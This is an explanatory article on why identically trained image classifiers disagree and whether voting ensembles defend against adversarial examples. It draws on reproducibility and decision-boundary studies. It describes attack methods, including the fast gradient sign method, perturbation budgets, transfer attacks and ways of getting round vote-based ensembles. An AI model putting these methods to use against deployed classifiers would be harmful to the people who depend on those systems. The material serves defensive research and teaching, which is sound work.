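# How identically trained classifiers differ, and what that means for ensemble defences

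## The idea of defending a classifier with a vote, and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. Part of that procedure is random, so two runs on the same data produce networks with different weights. The two networks score almost equally well on new pictures but label some of them differently. Engineers have long combined such copies to reduce ordinary mistakes, and some researchers have also proposed combining them as a defence against deliberate attack. They reason that if someone alters a picture slightly so that one copy mislabels it, the other copies will outvote that copy.

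A colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels by 32, can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A small ball around that point contains every picture an attacker could make by changing the photograph so slightly that a person would still see a cat. A trained network divides the same space into regions, one for each label. In this example, nearly all of the ball lies in the network's cat region, but a sliver on one side lies in its dog region. An attacker who moves the photograph into that sliver has a picture of a cat that the network labels a dog. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, illustrates this for a single classifier, with black lines for the borders between regions and a grey circle for the ball.

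The territories of three copies can differ within the same ball. In one case, the dog sliver enters from the left in copy A, from above in copy B and from the lower right in copy C. A picture that lies only in A's sliver gets "dog" from A and "cat" from the other two, so the vote returns "cat". The vote can be wrong only where at least two slivers overlap. If none overlap, the vote is correct everywhere in the ball, even though each copy alone is wrong in its own sliver. If all three slivers enter from the same side, voting helps very little. Much of the dispute over ensemble defences is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

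### Classifiers, regions and seeds

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point of the input space, the set of all possible inputs. A neural network does this by computing a score for each label and returning the label with the highest score. Each territory in the drawing is a decision region, the set of inputs to which the classifier gives one particular label. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the predicted label changes. The regions cover the entire space, including large areas of coloured static that resemble no photograph, but the training data determine them only near the examples.

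A training run begins with random weights. The procedure computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a small batch of examples, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction, then repeats these steps with the next batch, many thousands of times. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, which are the starting weights, the order of the data and, in some networks, which units the procedure temporarily switches off at each step. "Identically trained" networks have the same architecture (the layout of layers and connections), data and settings, but different seeds.

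An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, whose outputs are combined into one answer by a rule. Under majority vote, each member outputs one label and the most frequent label wins. Under averaging, the label with the highest mean score across members wins. Many papers on ensemble defences use averaging but call it voting, although the two rules can give different answers. If three members give "cat" scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and "dog" the remainder, the majority answer is "cat", but the mean score for "cat" is only 0.43, so averaging returns "dog". An attacker who drives one member to an extreme score can therefore change the answer under averaging, whereas under majority vote that member still has only one vote.

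Counting votes also produces no useful gradient, since the count does not change until some member switches its label. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can target the members' averaged scores instead or, as Biggio and Roli describe for other classifiers without gradients, attack a smooth approximation and use the resulting input against the vote.

### Attacks and how to measure them

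Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term adversarial example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. They posed the attack as finding the smallest change r to an image x for which f(x + r) = l, where f is the classifier and l is a wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Later work often fixes the largest change an attacker may make, called the perturbation budget or epsilon, and searches within that limit for the change that does the most damage. Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed budget for judging security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary when the budget allows a more confident error.

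An attack budget limits the size of a change, so it has to specify how size is measured. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) sets out the usual measures. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers of the cat photograph by 0.03, about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, the change has size 0.03 in the l-infinity norm and about 1.66 in the l2 norm. Changing one number from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms, which is within an l2 budget of 1.66 but far exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.03. A defence that works against attacks limited by one norm can fail against attacks limited by the other.

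Shifts of 0.03 can change a classifier's answer from cat to dog. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Many tiny changes add up if they all push the score the same way. Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each input by 0.03 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.03 × 3,072 × m, or about 92m. Random changes of the same size almost never line up like this, so they mostly cancel one another and move the score by something like 1.7m.

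With a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient again, this time with respect to the input rather than the weights. It shows which way to nudge each pixel value so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of size epsilon in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the set of weights and y is the correct label. Stronger attacks take many small steps and bring the image back within the budget after each one.

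Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the best attack found within the budget. If a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack changes 800 of those so that they are mislabelled, its robust accuracy is 5 per cent. The search for attacks can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but not lower.

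What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, which for an ensemble includes the weights of every member and the rule that combines them. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that assuming they do tests a system against the worst adversary. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example against one network and submits it to another. The first network may be a substitute the attacker trained. A good substitute for seed-only copies is easy to get, because anyone with the data and the training recipe can train another copy with a new seed.

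Ensembles compete with another defence, adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues minimise the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on the attacked one, recomputing the attack as the weights change. NIST counts adversarial training among three families of defence that have withstood strong attacks, along with randomized smoothing (labelling many noisy versions of an input) and formal verification. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, which explains much of the appeal of ensembles, since they tend to improve it.

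### From fault tolerance to defence

Researchers were combining neural networks long before they began attacking them. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed using groups of similar networks to reduce the error that remained after careful tuning, and listed fault-tolerant computing among their keywords. Security engineers came to the idea of combining classifiers separately. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could evade simple filters with a few well-chosen words, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, asked whether several classifiers together are harder to evade than one. They observed that spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems already combined classifiers, mostly on intuition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, and independently a group around Biggio, found that they could use gradients to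 construct adversarial examples for neural networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues considered the hypothesis that each model has its own quirks, so averaging many models would eliminate the adversarial examples. They tested it on networks that differed only in seed, and rejected it.

Researchers still proposed such defences. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, had noticed that attacks on a given class tend to produce a few particular wrong classes. For each class they trained one specialist network on those few classes and another on all the rest, and they added a generalist trained on everything. With ten classes that makes 21 networks, and exactly eleven of them cover each class. If all eleven vote for a class, those eleven decide the answer. Otherwise the system averages all 21, which tends to give a low score,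 and it can refuse to answer when the score falls below a threshold. Within months *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) presented an attack on this design and argued that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. That September Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they described as the first use of ensembles as the sole defence. Their simplest ensemble was a set of networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights.

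### The four premises

The case for such a defence rests on four premises, each of which can fail separately.

1. Copies of a network that differ only in seed end up as different classifiers.
2. They differ in which inputs they get wrong.
3. An input built to fool one copy leaves most of the others right.
4. An attacker who knows every copy still cannot find, within the budget, an input that fools most of them.

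Premise 1 can easily hold without helping the defence. Two networks can have entirely different weights and nearly the same decision regions, and Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) found strong similarities between the regions of repeated runs in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. The regions can also differ mainly on images that look like static, which nobody submits. Premise 2 is more demanding, because the differences must occur on inputs that arise in practice and must make the members err on different inputs. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since one member can call a cat a dog while another calls it a fox, and both are wrong.

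The first two premises are enough for natural error, meaning the mistakes a classifier makes when nobody is attacking it, provided the members are reasonably accurate. Natural error is an average over the inputs that arrive, so if most members fail together on one picture in a thousand, the vote is wrong about once in a thousand pictures, which most users would accept. But an attacker can search for inputs that make most members fail together. If the ball around every photograph contains even one such point within the attacker's reach, the vote's robust accuracy is zero, even though its natural error may be tiny. Low error correlation on ordinary test images, however well established, is therefore not enough to support a claim about attacks, which also needs premises 3 and 4.

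Even critics of premise 3 find it intuitive. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples carry over between networks, though they wrote that one would naturally expect the exact form of an adversarial perturbation to be an accident of a particular training run. If it were, a new seed would move the slivers and premise 3 would follow. How often slivers in different copies overlap depends largely on their shape. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and small, scattered pockets in different copies would seldom coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for broad, continuous regions that an attacker reaches by moving far enough in roughly the right direction, which makes overlap much more likely. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) bases its case for ensembles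 on a cautious form of premise 3, that an attack on one member "may not fool" the others consistently. Its early evidence for the premise came from attacks made without any knowledge of the ensemble.

Premise 4 implies premise 3, since anything an attacker builds against one member also lies inside the budget. Premise 3 does not imply premise 4, as the linear classifier shows. Suppose three linear members have weights that are all of size m but whose signs are unrelated between members. Each outputs "cat" when its score is above zero, and each gives the photograph a score of 30m. An attack on the first member alone lowers that member's score by 92m and fools it. The changes mostly cancel on the other two, which still output "cat", so premise 3 holds. If the attacker instead moves each input in whichever direction lowers the scores of at least two of the three members, about three quarters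 of the changes lower any given member's score and the rest raise it. Each score then falls by half of 92m, or 46m, and all three members output "dog", within the same budget of 0.03. The example shows that members can share no weaknesses in the sense of premise 3 and still all be fooled by an attack aimed at all of them, though it proves nothing about how real networks behave, since they are not linear.

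Strauss and colleagues used both kinds of attack in their tests. One follows the gradient of a single member, which bears on premise 3, and the other follows the average of all the members' gradients, which is a first attempt at testing premise 4. They also came close to stating premise 4, writing that for small budgets they could not find an attack that defeated the majority of their classifiers. But premise 4 is a claim about every input in the ball, so a single successful attack refutes it for that image, while failed attacks leave it open unless someone can prove that no better attack exists.

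## How much two training runs of the same network differ

Two runs of the same training recipe can differ because of the random seed or because of rounding errors in the hardware. The seed determines the starting weights, the data order, and the random crops and mirror flips applied to the images, known as data augmentation. Rounding errors can vary even when the seed is the same. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel, in whatever order the partial sums become ready, and rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digit of the total. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on repeatability has concentrated on choices in the algorithm and paid too little attention to the tools that run it.

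In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured how much each cause contributes. They trained a ResNet, a common image network with connections that skip over layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. They ran each setting five times and recorded the disagreement rate on the test images, which they call churn. On an ordinary processor, runs that shared nothing disagreed on 7.96 per cent of the images. The rate was 7.87 per cent when runs shared only data order and augmentation, 5.74 per cent when they shared only starting weights, and zero when they shared everything. On a graphics processor, runs that shared everything still disagreed on 3.7 per cent of the images. Those runs differed only in rounding, and their weights had diverged within 100 steps.

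The effects of these sources of variation are not additive. Varying the data order appears to make no difference when the starting weights also vary, but varying only the order and augmentation still produces 5.74 per cent disagreement. Any one source is enough to make runs diverge, and a second then adds little.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) also found that starting weights have the largest effect, and that the effect of data order grows when training takes larger steps. But *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Bouthillier and colleagues that found the opposite. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone building an ensemble, since a new seed changes both the starting weights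 and the data order.

### How a tiny change grows

The smallest cause anyone has tried is a single bit. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a network, then trained it again with every random choice held the same, except that they picked one weight in the first layer and altered it by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can register. They express the result as a condition number, the size of the change in the outcome divided by the size of the change in the starting weights. It came to about 18 million when the outcome was the loss and 260 million when it was accuracy. (Banerjee and colleagues mention a later study by Jordan that also changed a single bit, with a similar result.)

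Summers and Dinneen conclude that any cause that changes the weights at all will make runs vary at least as much as a one-bit change does. That explains why causes as different as a shuffled data set and a rounding error have such similar effects. But the one-bit effect is only a minimum, and the causes are not quite interchangeable. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, rounding alone gave 3.7 per cent disagreement, against 7.73 per cent on the same hardware when the starting weights varied too.

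Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, located this sensitivity in time. They trained a network up to some step, made a copy, nudged the copy's weights slightly, and then trained both to the end with identical data order, identical augmentation and no hardware noise. Any difference at the end therefore came from the nudge. They measured it in four ways. The simplest is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Another is the loss barrier, which asks what happens if you blend the two networks' weights in proportions α and 1 − α:

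barrier = the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

Here ℓ is the training loss, and θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.01, but the network halfway between them does no better than guessing among ten classes, which gives a loss of about 2.3. The barrier is then about 2.29. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same loss basin, a connected region of low loss.

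The other two measures check whether the barrier reflects a real difference between the networks. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's function, so a barrier might reflect only a different ordering of units. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the barrier again. They also compared the networks' internal features.

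For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a nudge of 0.01 per cent at the start of training produced large barriers, and changing a single weight was enough. The same nudges had far less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training, which is half a pass through the data in a run of 100 passes. After half of the training, only nudges about a tenth the size of the original random weights produced any barrier. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks really compute different functions, though they allow that a better method of matching units might lower them.

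The comparison with the butterfly of chaos theory is loose, because neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, whereas a simple chaotic system would predict that both do. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the step size each made the early phase of training more stable, and combining them helped further, but even then a small change at the very start left a barrier.

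Networks that started from pre-trained weights varied orders of magnitude less between training runs than networks that started from random ones. An ensemble built by fine-tuning one pre-trained network several times should therefore have members that are more alike than those in most of this literature. On some language tasks, however, longer pre-training made the fine-tuned networks vary more.

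### Different weights and different labels

A large difference in weights is weak evidence that two classifiers behave differently. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of separately trained networks are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but so are almost any two directions picked at random in a space with very many dimensions. The units of a single 64-unit layer can also be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders, which all compute the same function with different weights.

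Fort and colleagues therefore compared labels as well. They saved each network at many points during training and measured how often each pair of snapshots disagreed. Snapshots from different runs disagreed much more than snapshots from the same run, which mostly agreed. They also made variants of a finished network without retraining it, for example by switching off random units or moving the weights in random directions. Some of these variants gave labels close to the original's even though their weights were far from it. They concluded that different random starts lead to "entirely different modes", meaning distinct functions rather than distinct weights.

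A network that guesses at random will disagree often with any other network, so disagreement must be judged alongside accuracy. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted networks on a "diversity–accuracy plane", with accuracy on one axis and, on the other, the rate of disagreement with a reference network divided by the plotted network's own error rate. Variants made from a single run gained disagreement only by losing accuracy. Separately trained networks disagreed more while keeping their accuracy, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and stronger networks.

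The plane also has an upper curve, for two networks whose mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b and there are C classes, the expected disagreement rate is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover images that exactly one network gets right, and the last covers images that both get wrong with different labels. Real networks fall below this curve. The gap can be calculated from the disagreement rates that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured over ten runs on each of several datasets, including CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

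| Collection | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Rate if mistakes were unrelated | Disagreement on images one network got right | Disagreement on images it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 11.7% | 2.62% | 53.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 46.3% | 11.42% | 68.77% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.22% | 42.2% | 5.87% | 44.77% |

On CIFAR-10 the accuracy of the runs varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but any two of them gave different labels to roughly one image in eighteen. Accuracy tables hide these differences because gains on some images cancelled losses on others. The runs also shared many errors, which limits what a vote between them can correct. When one network mislabelled a CIFAR-10 image, a second run gave it a different label 54 per cent of the time (last column) and the same wrong label the other 46 per cent. If mistakes were unrelated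 and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the second run would repeat the wrong label less than 1 per cent of the time.

The disagreements fall mostly on images for which at least one network has a small lead, meaning a small gap between its highest and second-highest scores. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Two networks can label an image differently only if their scores for it differ, in total, by more than the smaller of the two leads. If both networks lead by 0.6, their scores must differ by more than 0.6 in total for the labels to differ. The scores also shifted considerably from run to run, so the disagreements are not just random flips between near-equal scores.

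Unfamiliar inputs widen the gap. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured the difference between the networks' scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the scores are identical. It was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 between snapshots of a single run.

Many researchers concluded from this work that an ensemble needs members from different loss basins. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this by building ensembles whose members all share a basin. The most direct method was to train one network for a few passes through the data, past the sensitive early phase, and then split it into five runs with different data orders. The paper compared this ensemble with an ordinary one made from five fully separate runs.

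On CIFAR-10 the single-basin ensemble reached 94.17 per cent accuracy, against 94.43 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it reached 75.92, against 78.15 for the ordinary ensemble and an average of 73.44 for a single network, so it captured about half of the benefit of ensembling. Training the members to imitate an ordinary ensemble while keeping them inside one basin closed much of the remaining gap. So a single basin contains networks different enough to make a good ensemble, although ordinary training from a shared starting point doesn't find them on its own. This weakens the link between basins and diversity, but it doesn't contradict the finding by Fort and colleagues that separate random starts give different labels. Barriers, like distances between weights, are therefore an unreliable guide to how differently two networks classify.

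### The regions between images

Test images sample a classifier's decision regions only at scattered points. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with two boundary curves drawn through the same data. The two classifiers are equally accurate, and their disagreement rate depends on how much of the data lies between the curves. The curves can diverge where there are no data without affecting the rate.

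Somepalli and colleagues compared how two networks label the space between training images. They picked three training images at random, say a cat, a dog and a frog. Three points define a plane, so the images define a two-dimensional slice through the 3,072-dimensional space of pictures. Every point on the slice is a picture. The point halfway between the cat and the dog looks like a double exposure of both, and a point near the middle of the triangle looks like a faint overlay of all three. They sampled points across the triangle and a little beyond it, and coloured each one by the label a network gave it. They did the same with a second network and compared the two maps.

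The paper's reproducibility score is the share of sampled points to which both networks give the same label, averaged over many slices. If two networks agree on eight of ten points on one slice, that slice scores 0.8. If they agree on nine of ten on a second slice, the score over both is 0.85. The score measures plain agreement, although the paper likens it to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap. A true intersection over union for the first slice would be 0.67, which is the eight shared labellings divided by twelve distinct ones (the eight shared, plus two from each network where they disagree). The real score covers 500 triplets with 2,500 points on each slice, or 1.25 million points in all.

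They applied the score to several architectures and three training procedures. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic procedure, takes small steps against the gradient. Adam is a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer cut a picture into patches and process them together. ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture.

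| Network | Score with Adam | Score with SGD | Score with SGD and SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| Vision Transformer | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |

The corners of each slice are training images, which a well-trained network usually labels correctly, so two networks that have learned the data will agree near the corners even if they differ elsewhere. A score of 84 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. A more accurate network also does not always score higher. When both were trained with SGD, the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the Vision Transformer, but its regions were less reproducible.

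Width strongly affects how reproducible a network's regions are. Among the convolutional networks, wider ones scored higher, and the widest in the study scored highest of all. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues, who used a different method and found that wide, shallow networks are less sensitive to disturbances early in training. They also found that training is less stable with Adam than with SGD, which matches the ResNet-18 scores.

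Somepalli and colleagues then varied the width of a ResNet-18 from very narrow to the standard size. In one set of runs, they gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels. Near a width of 10 (the standard is 64), the network becomes just large enough to fit nearly all of its training labels, a point called the interpolation threshold. At this width, the decision regions broke into many small fragments, whose locations differed from run to run. Both narrower and wider networks had fewer regions, and those regions were more reproducible. When all the labels were correct, the same fragmentation occurred but was much milder.

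An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed varies most at the threshold, where the mislabelled data also reduced accuracy the most. Large modern networks are well past this threshold, and a new seed changes their decision regions less.

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, found a similar link between agreement across runs and accuracy. Their "decision boundary variability" is the rate at which repeated runs disagree, measured on 100,000 artificial images from a generator trained to imitate CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It fell as training went on and as the training set grew, and it rose when some labels were wrong. In each comparison, the settings with better test accuracy tended to have lower variability. Adversarial training raised variability and lowered accuracy. It is hard to say how much the extra variability would help an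 ensemble of adversarially trained networks, because networks that make more mistakes also have more room to disagree.

Networks behave differently again on inputs far from any photograph. Somepalli and colleagues drew slices through images of random coloured static and found large areas where a network gave every image the same label. One network labelled all of these areas "bird", while another split them between "frog" and "automobile". The researchers also proved that such large areas are more or less inevitable. If a network's score can change only by a limited amount between opposite corners of the input space, the score becomes nearly constant over almost all of that space as the number of pixels grows. Two copies might therefore agree on nearly every random image or on almost none, depending on which label each favours there, and neither result would be evidence of how they treat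 real pictures.

### Two conclusions from two kinds of sample

Fort and colleagues and Somepalli and colleagues sampled different inputs and made different comparisons, which is why "entirely different modes" and "the same model twice" sound like opposite findings. Fort and colleagues used test images, most of which lie well inside a region that all the copies share, and found that separate runs are far apart compared with snapshots of a single run. Somepalli and colleagues used blends of training images and found that repeated runs look alike compared with networks of other architectures.

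The study that stresses similarity found more raw disagreement. Two runs of ResNet-18 trained with SGD agreed on 83.74 per cent of the blended pictures, so they disagreed on about 16 per cent. That much disagreement would be impossible on test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Each of these networks mislabels 4.7 per cent of test images, which caps their disagreement at 9.4 per cent. The two studies are therefore compatible. Premise 1 is true in the fairly modest sense that a new seed leaves the broad layout of the regions in place but moves the borders, which run mostly through blends and ambiguous pictures rather than clear photographs.

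Neither study examined the region around an image that an attacker can reach. If two photographs differ by 0.3 in each of their 3,072 values, they are about 16.6 apart in the l2 norm. If the 2,500 points on a slice form a square grid, 50 to a side, neighbouring points are then around 0.4 apart, which is too coarse to show much of what happens within an attacker's reach. The slices also point towards other photographs, a direction an attacker has no particular reason to take.

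Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 test images, all labelled correctly by their networks, were from decision boundaries. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would move it across a boundary. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest such change at right angles to all those already found, up to 50 directions. Finally, they measured the distance to the boundary along random directions between these 50.

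For an ordinarily trained network, a change of 0.25 in the l2 norm along the direction in which the decision boundary was closest cut accuracy from 95.25 per cent to 1.91 per cent. The same size of change along the tenth direction cut it to 10.48 per cent. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and the boundary was usually close between these directions too. These measurements fit the broad adversarial regions described by Goodfellow and colleagues better than the scattered pockets described by Szegedy and colleagues.

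Changing the architecture made little difference to these distances, but adversarial training pushed the boundary much farther from the images and flattened it. A change of 0.25 along the shortest direction reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 90.83 to 79.93 per cent.

Paiton and colleagues also checked whether the seed matters. They trained networks with five different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured how far each image was from the boundary in each network. The distances varied less between seeds than between images, so they used only one seed for each of their CIFAR-10 networks. That is reasonable for their purpose, but digits are much easier to classify than photographs. The check also compared only the distance to the boundary and not its direction, so it doesn't show whether an attack on one copy would also fool another.

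## Whether the two networks learn the same features

The comparisons so far used the networks' weights or the labels they give. We can also compare their features, which are the quantities a network computes on the way from a picture to a label. For example, a feature might be the output of a unit that is high when the picture contains a wheel. A layer's features for one picture form a list of numbers called the picture's representation. In the last step, the readout, the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score for a label.

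The statement that two networks "learned different features" can mean three things:

- They have the same features in different coordinates. One network has a unit for wheels and a unit for headlights, while the other has two units that each respond to a mixture of wheels and headlights.
- They have different features that yield the same labels. One network recognises cars by their wheels and the other by their headlights, and the photographs show both.
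- They have different features that yield different labels on unusual inputs. A photograph taken from the front hides the wheels, so only the network that relies on headlights calls it a car.

A vote among networks can improve on a single network only when the networks give different labels. Learning different features could matter under attack even if it makes no difference on ordinary photographs, because an attacker's altered picture may be an unusual input.

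### The same features in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a short proof that two networks can differ inside and still compute the same function. Write the first network's score as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w is the list of readout weights. Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing features that can be undone. Give the second network the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. Its score is then

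(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

which is the first network's score for every possible input.

Suppose the first network measures wheels (a) and headlights (b), and scores "car" as 2a + b. A picture with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 7. Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second network's features are then a − b and b, and its readout weights are 2 and 3. For the same picture, its features are 2 and 1, so its score is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. The two scores match for every picture because 2(a − b) + 3b = 2a + b.

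The two networks can differ in which pictures they represent as similar. Take three pictures whose features in the first network are A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (6, 3). A is closer to B (a distance of 2.8) than to C (3.6). In the second network, the same pictures have the features (2, 1), (−2, 3) and (3, 3), and A is closer to C (2.2) than to B (4.5). Yet the networks' decision regions are identical, so every adversarial example for one also fools the other, and a vote between them adds no protection. Different internal features therefore don't prove that decision regions differ. Gupta and colleagues drew a different conclusion, that an attack on internal features may not carry over to another network even when an attack on the picture does. They also tested this on ten networks that differed only in seed.

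*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how much a network's hidden representations can vary while it still solves the same task. For networks with two linear layers, the paper derives every setting of the weights that solves a given task perfectly. In one of these solutions, the hidden representations of the training items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Requiring resistance to noise in the weights forced the representations to reflect the task, but requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs did not. Simulations with nonlinear networks, which are closer to real ones, gave the same pattern.

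Similar representations don't guarantee similar labels either. If the second network kept the features a and b but used readout weights of 1 and 2, it would compute a different function from the same representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function, but it defines function by what an ideal readout could extract from the features, not by what each network's own readout outputs. The paper also proves that similar function doesn't guarantee similar representations, since two networks can keep the same information about the label while discarding different irrelevant details.

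### Comparing units and distances

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet with different starting weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one copy, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of another copy whose output correlated with it most closely. Some units had nearly perfect matches, but 17 per cent of those in the first layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent over the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

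A unit without a counterpart may represent a feature that the other copy lacks or spreads over several units. To find out which, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty for using many of them. About five units gave a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. The early layers therefore seem to hold many of the same features in slightly different coordinates. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting method had failed.

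Neuroscientists often compare distances between responses instead of matching units, a method called representational similarity analysis. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, applied it to ten copies of a small convolutional network that differed only in starting weights and scored between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. They recorded each layer's responses to 1,000 test images and computed the distance between the responses for every pair of images. They then squared the correlation between two copies' lists of distances to get the share of variation the lists have in common.

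Mehrer and colleagues found that the networks' first layers were highly similar, but by the last layer the shared variation had fallen to 44 per cent. The lowest figures for two other architectures were 71 and 62 per cent. Changing the starting weights altered the distances between pictures about as much as training on entirely separate photographs of the same classes did. Most of the difference between networks lay within classes. Comparing only the average positions of the ten classes gave a shared variation of 88 per cent in the last layer. The networks arranged the classes in much the same way but placed individual pictures differently within them, which need not change any label.

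The 44 per cent also depends on using a distance based on correlation, since ordinary straight-line distance gave 74 per cent. According to Almudévar and Ortega, representational similarity analysis ignores rotations and uniform scaling, as does centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that compares tables of similarities between pictures. Neither ignores the uneven mixing in the example with wheels and headlights, so two networks that compute the same function could still be scored as different. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the networks learned different features or the same features in different coordinates.

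### Claims that networks converge as they grow

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of AI models are becoming more alike. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, and it proposes that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If that also applied to copies of one network, the large networks in an ensemble might differ from each other less than small ones do.

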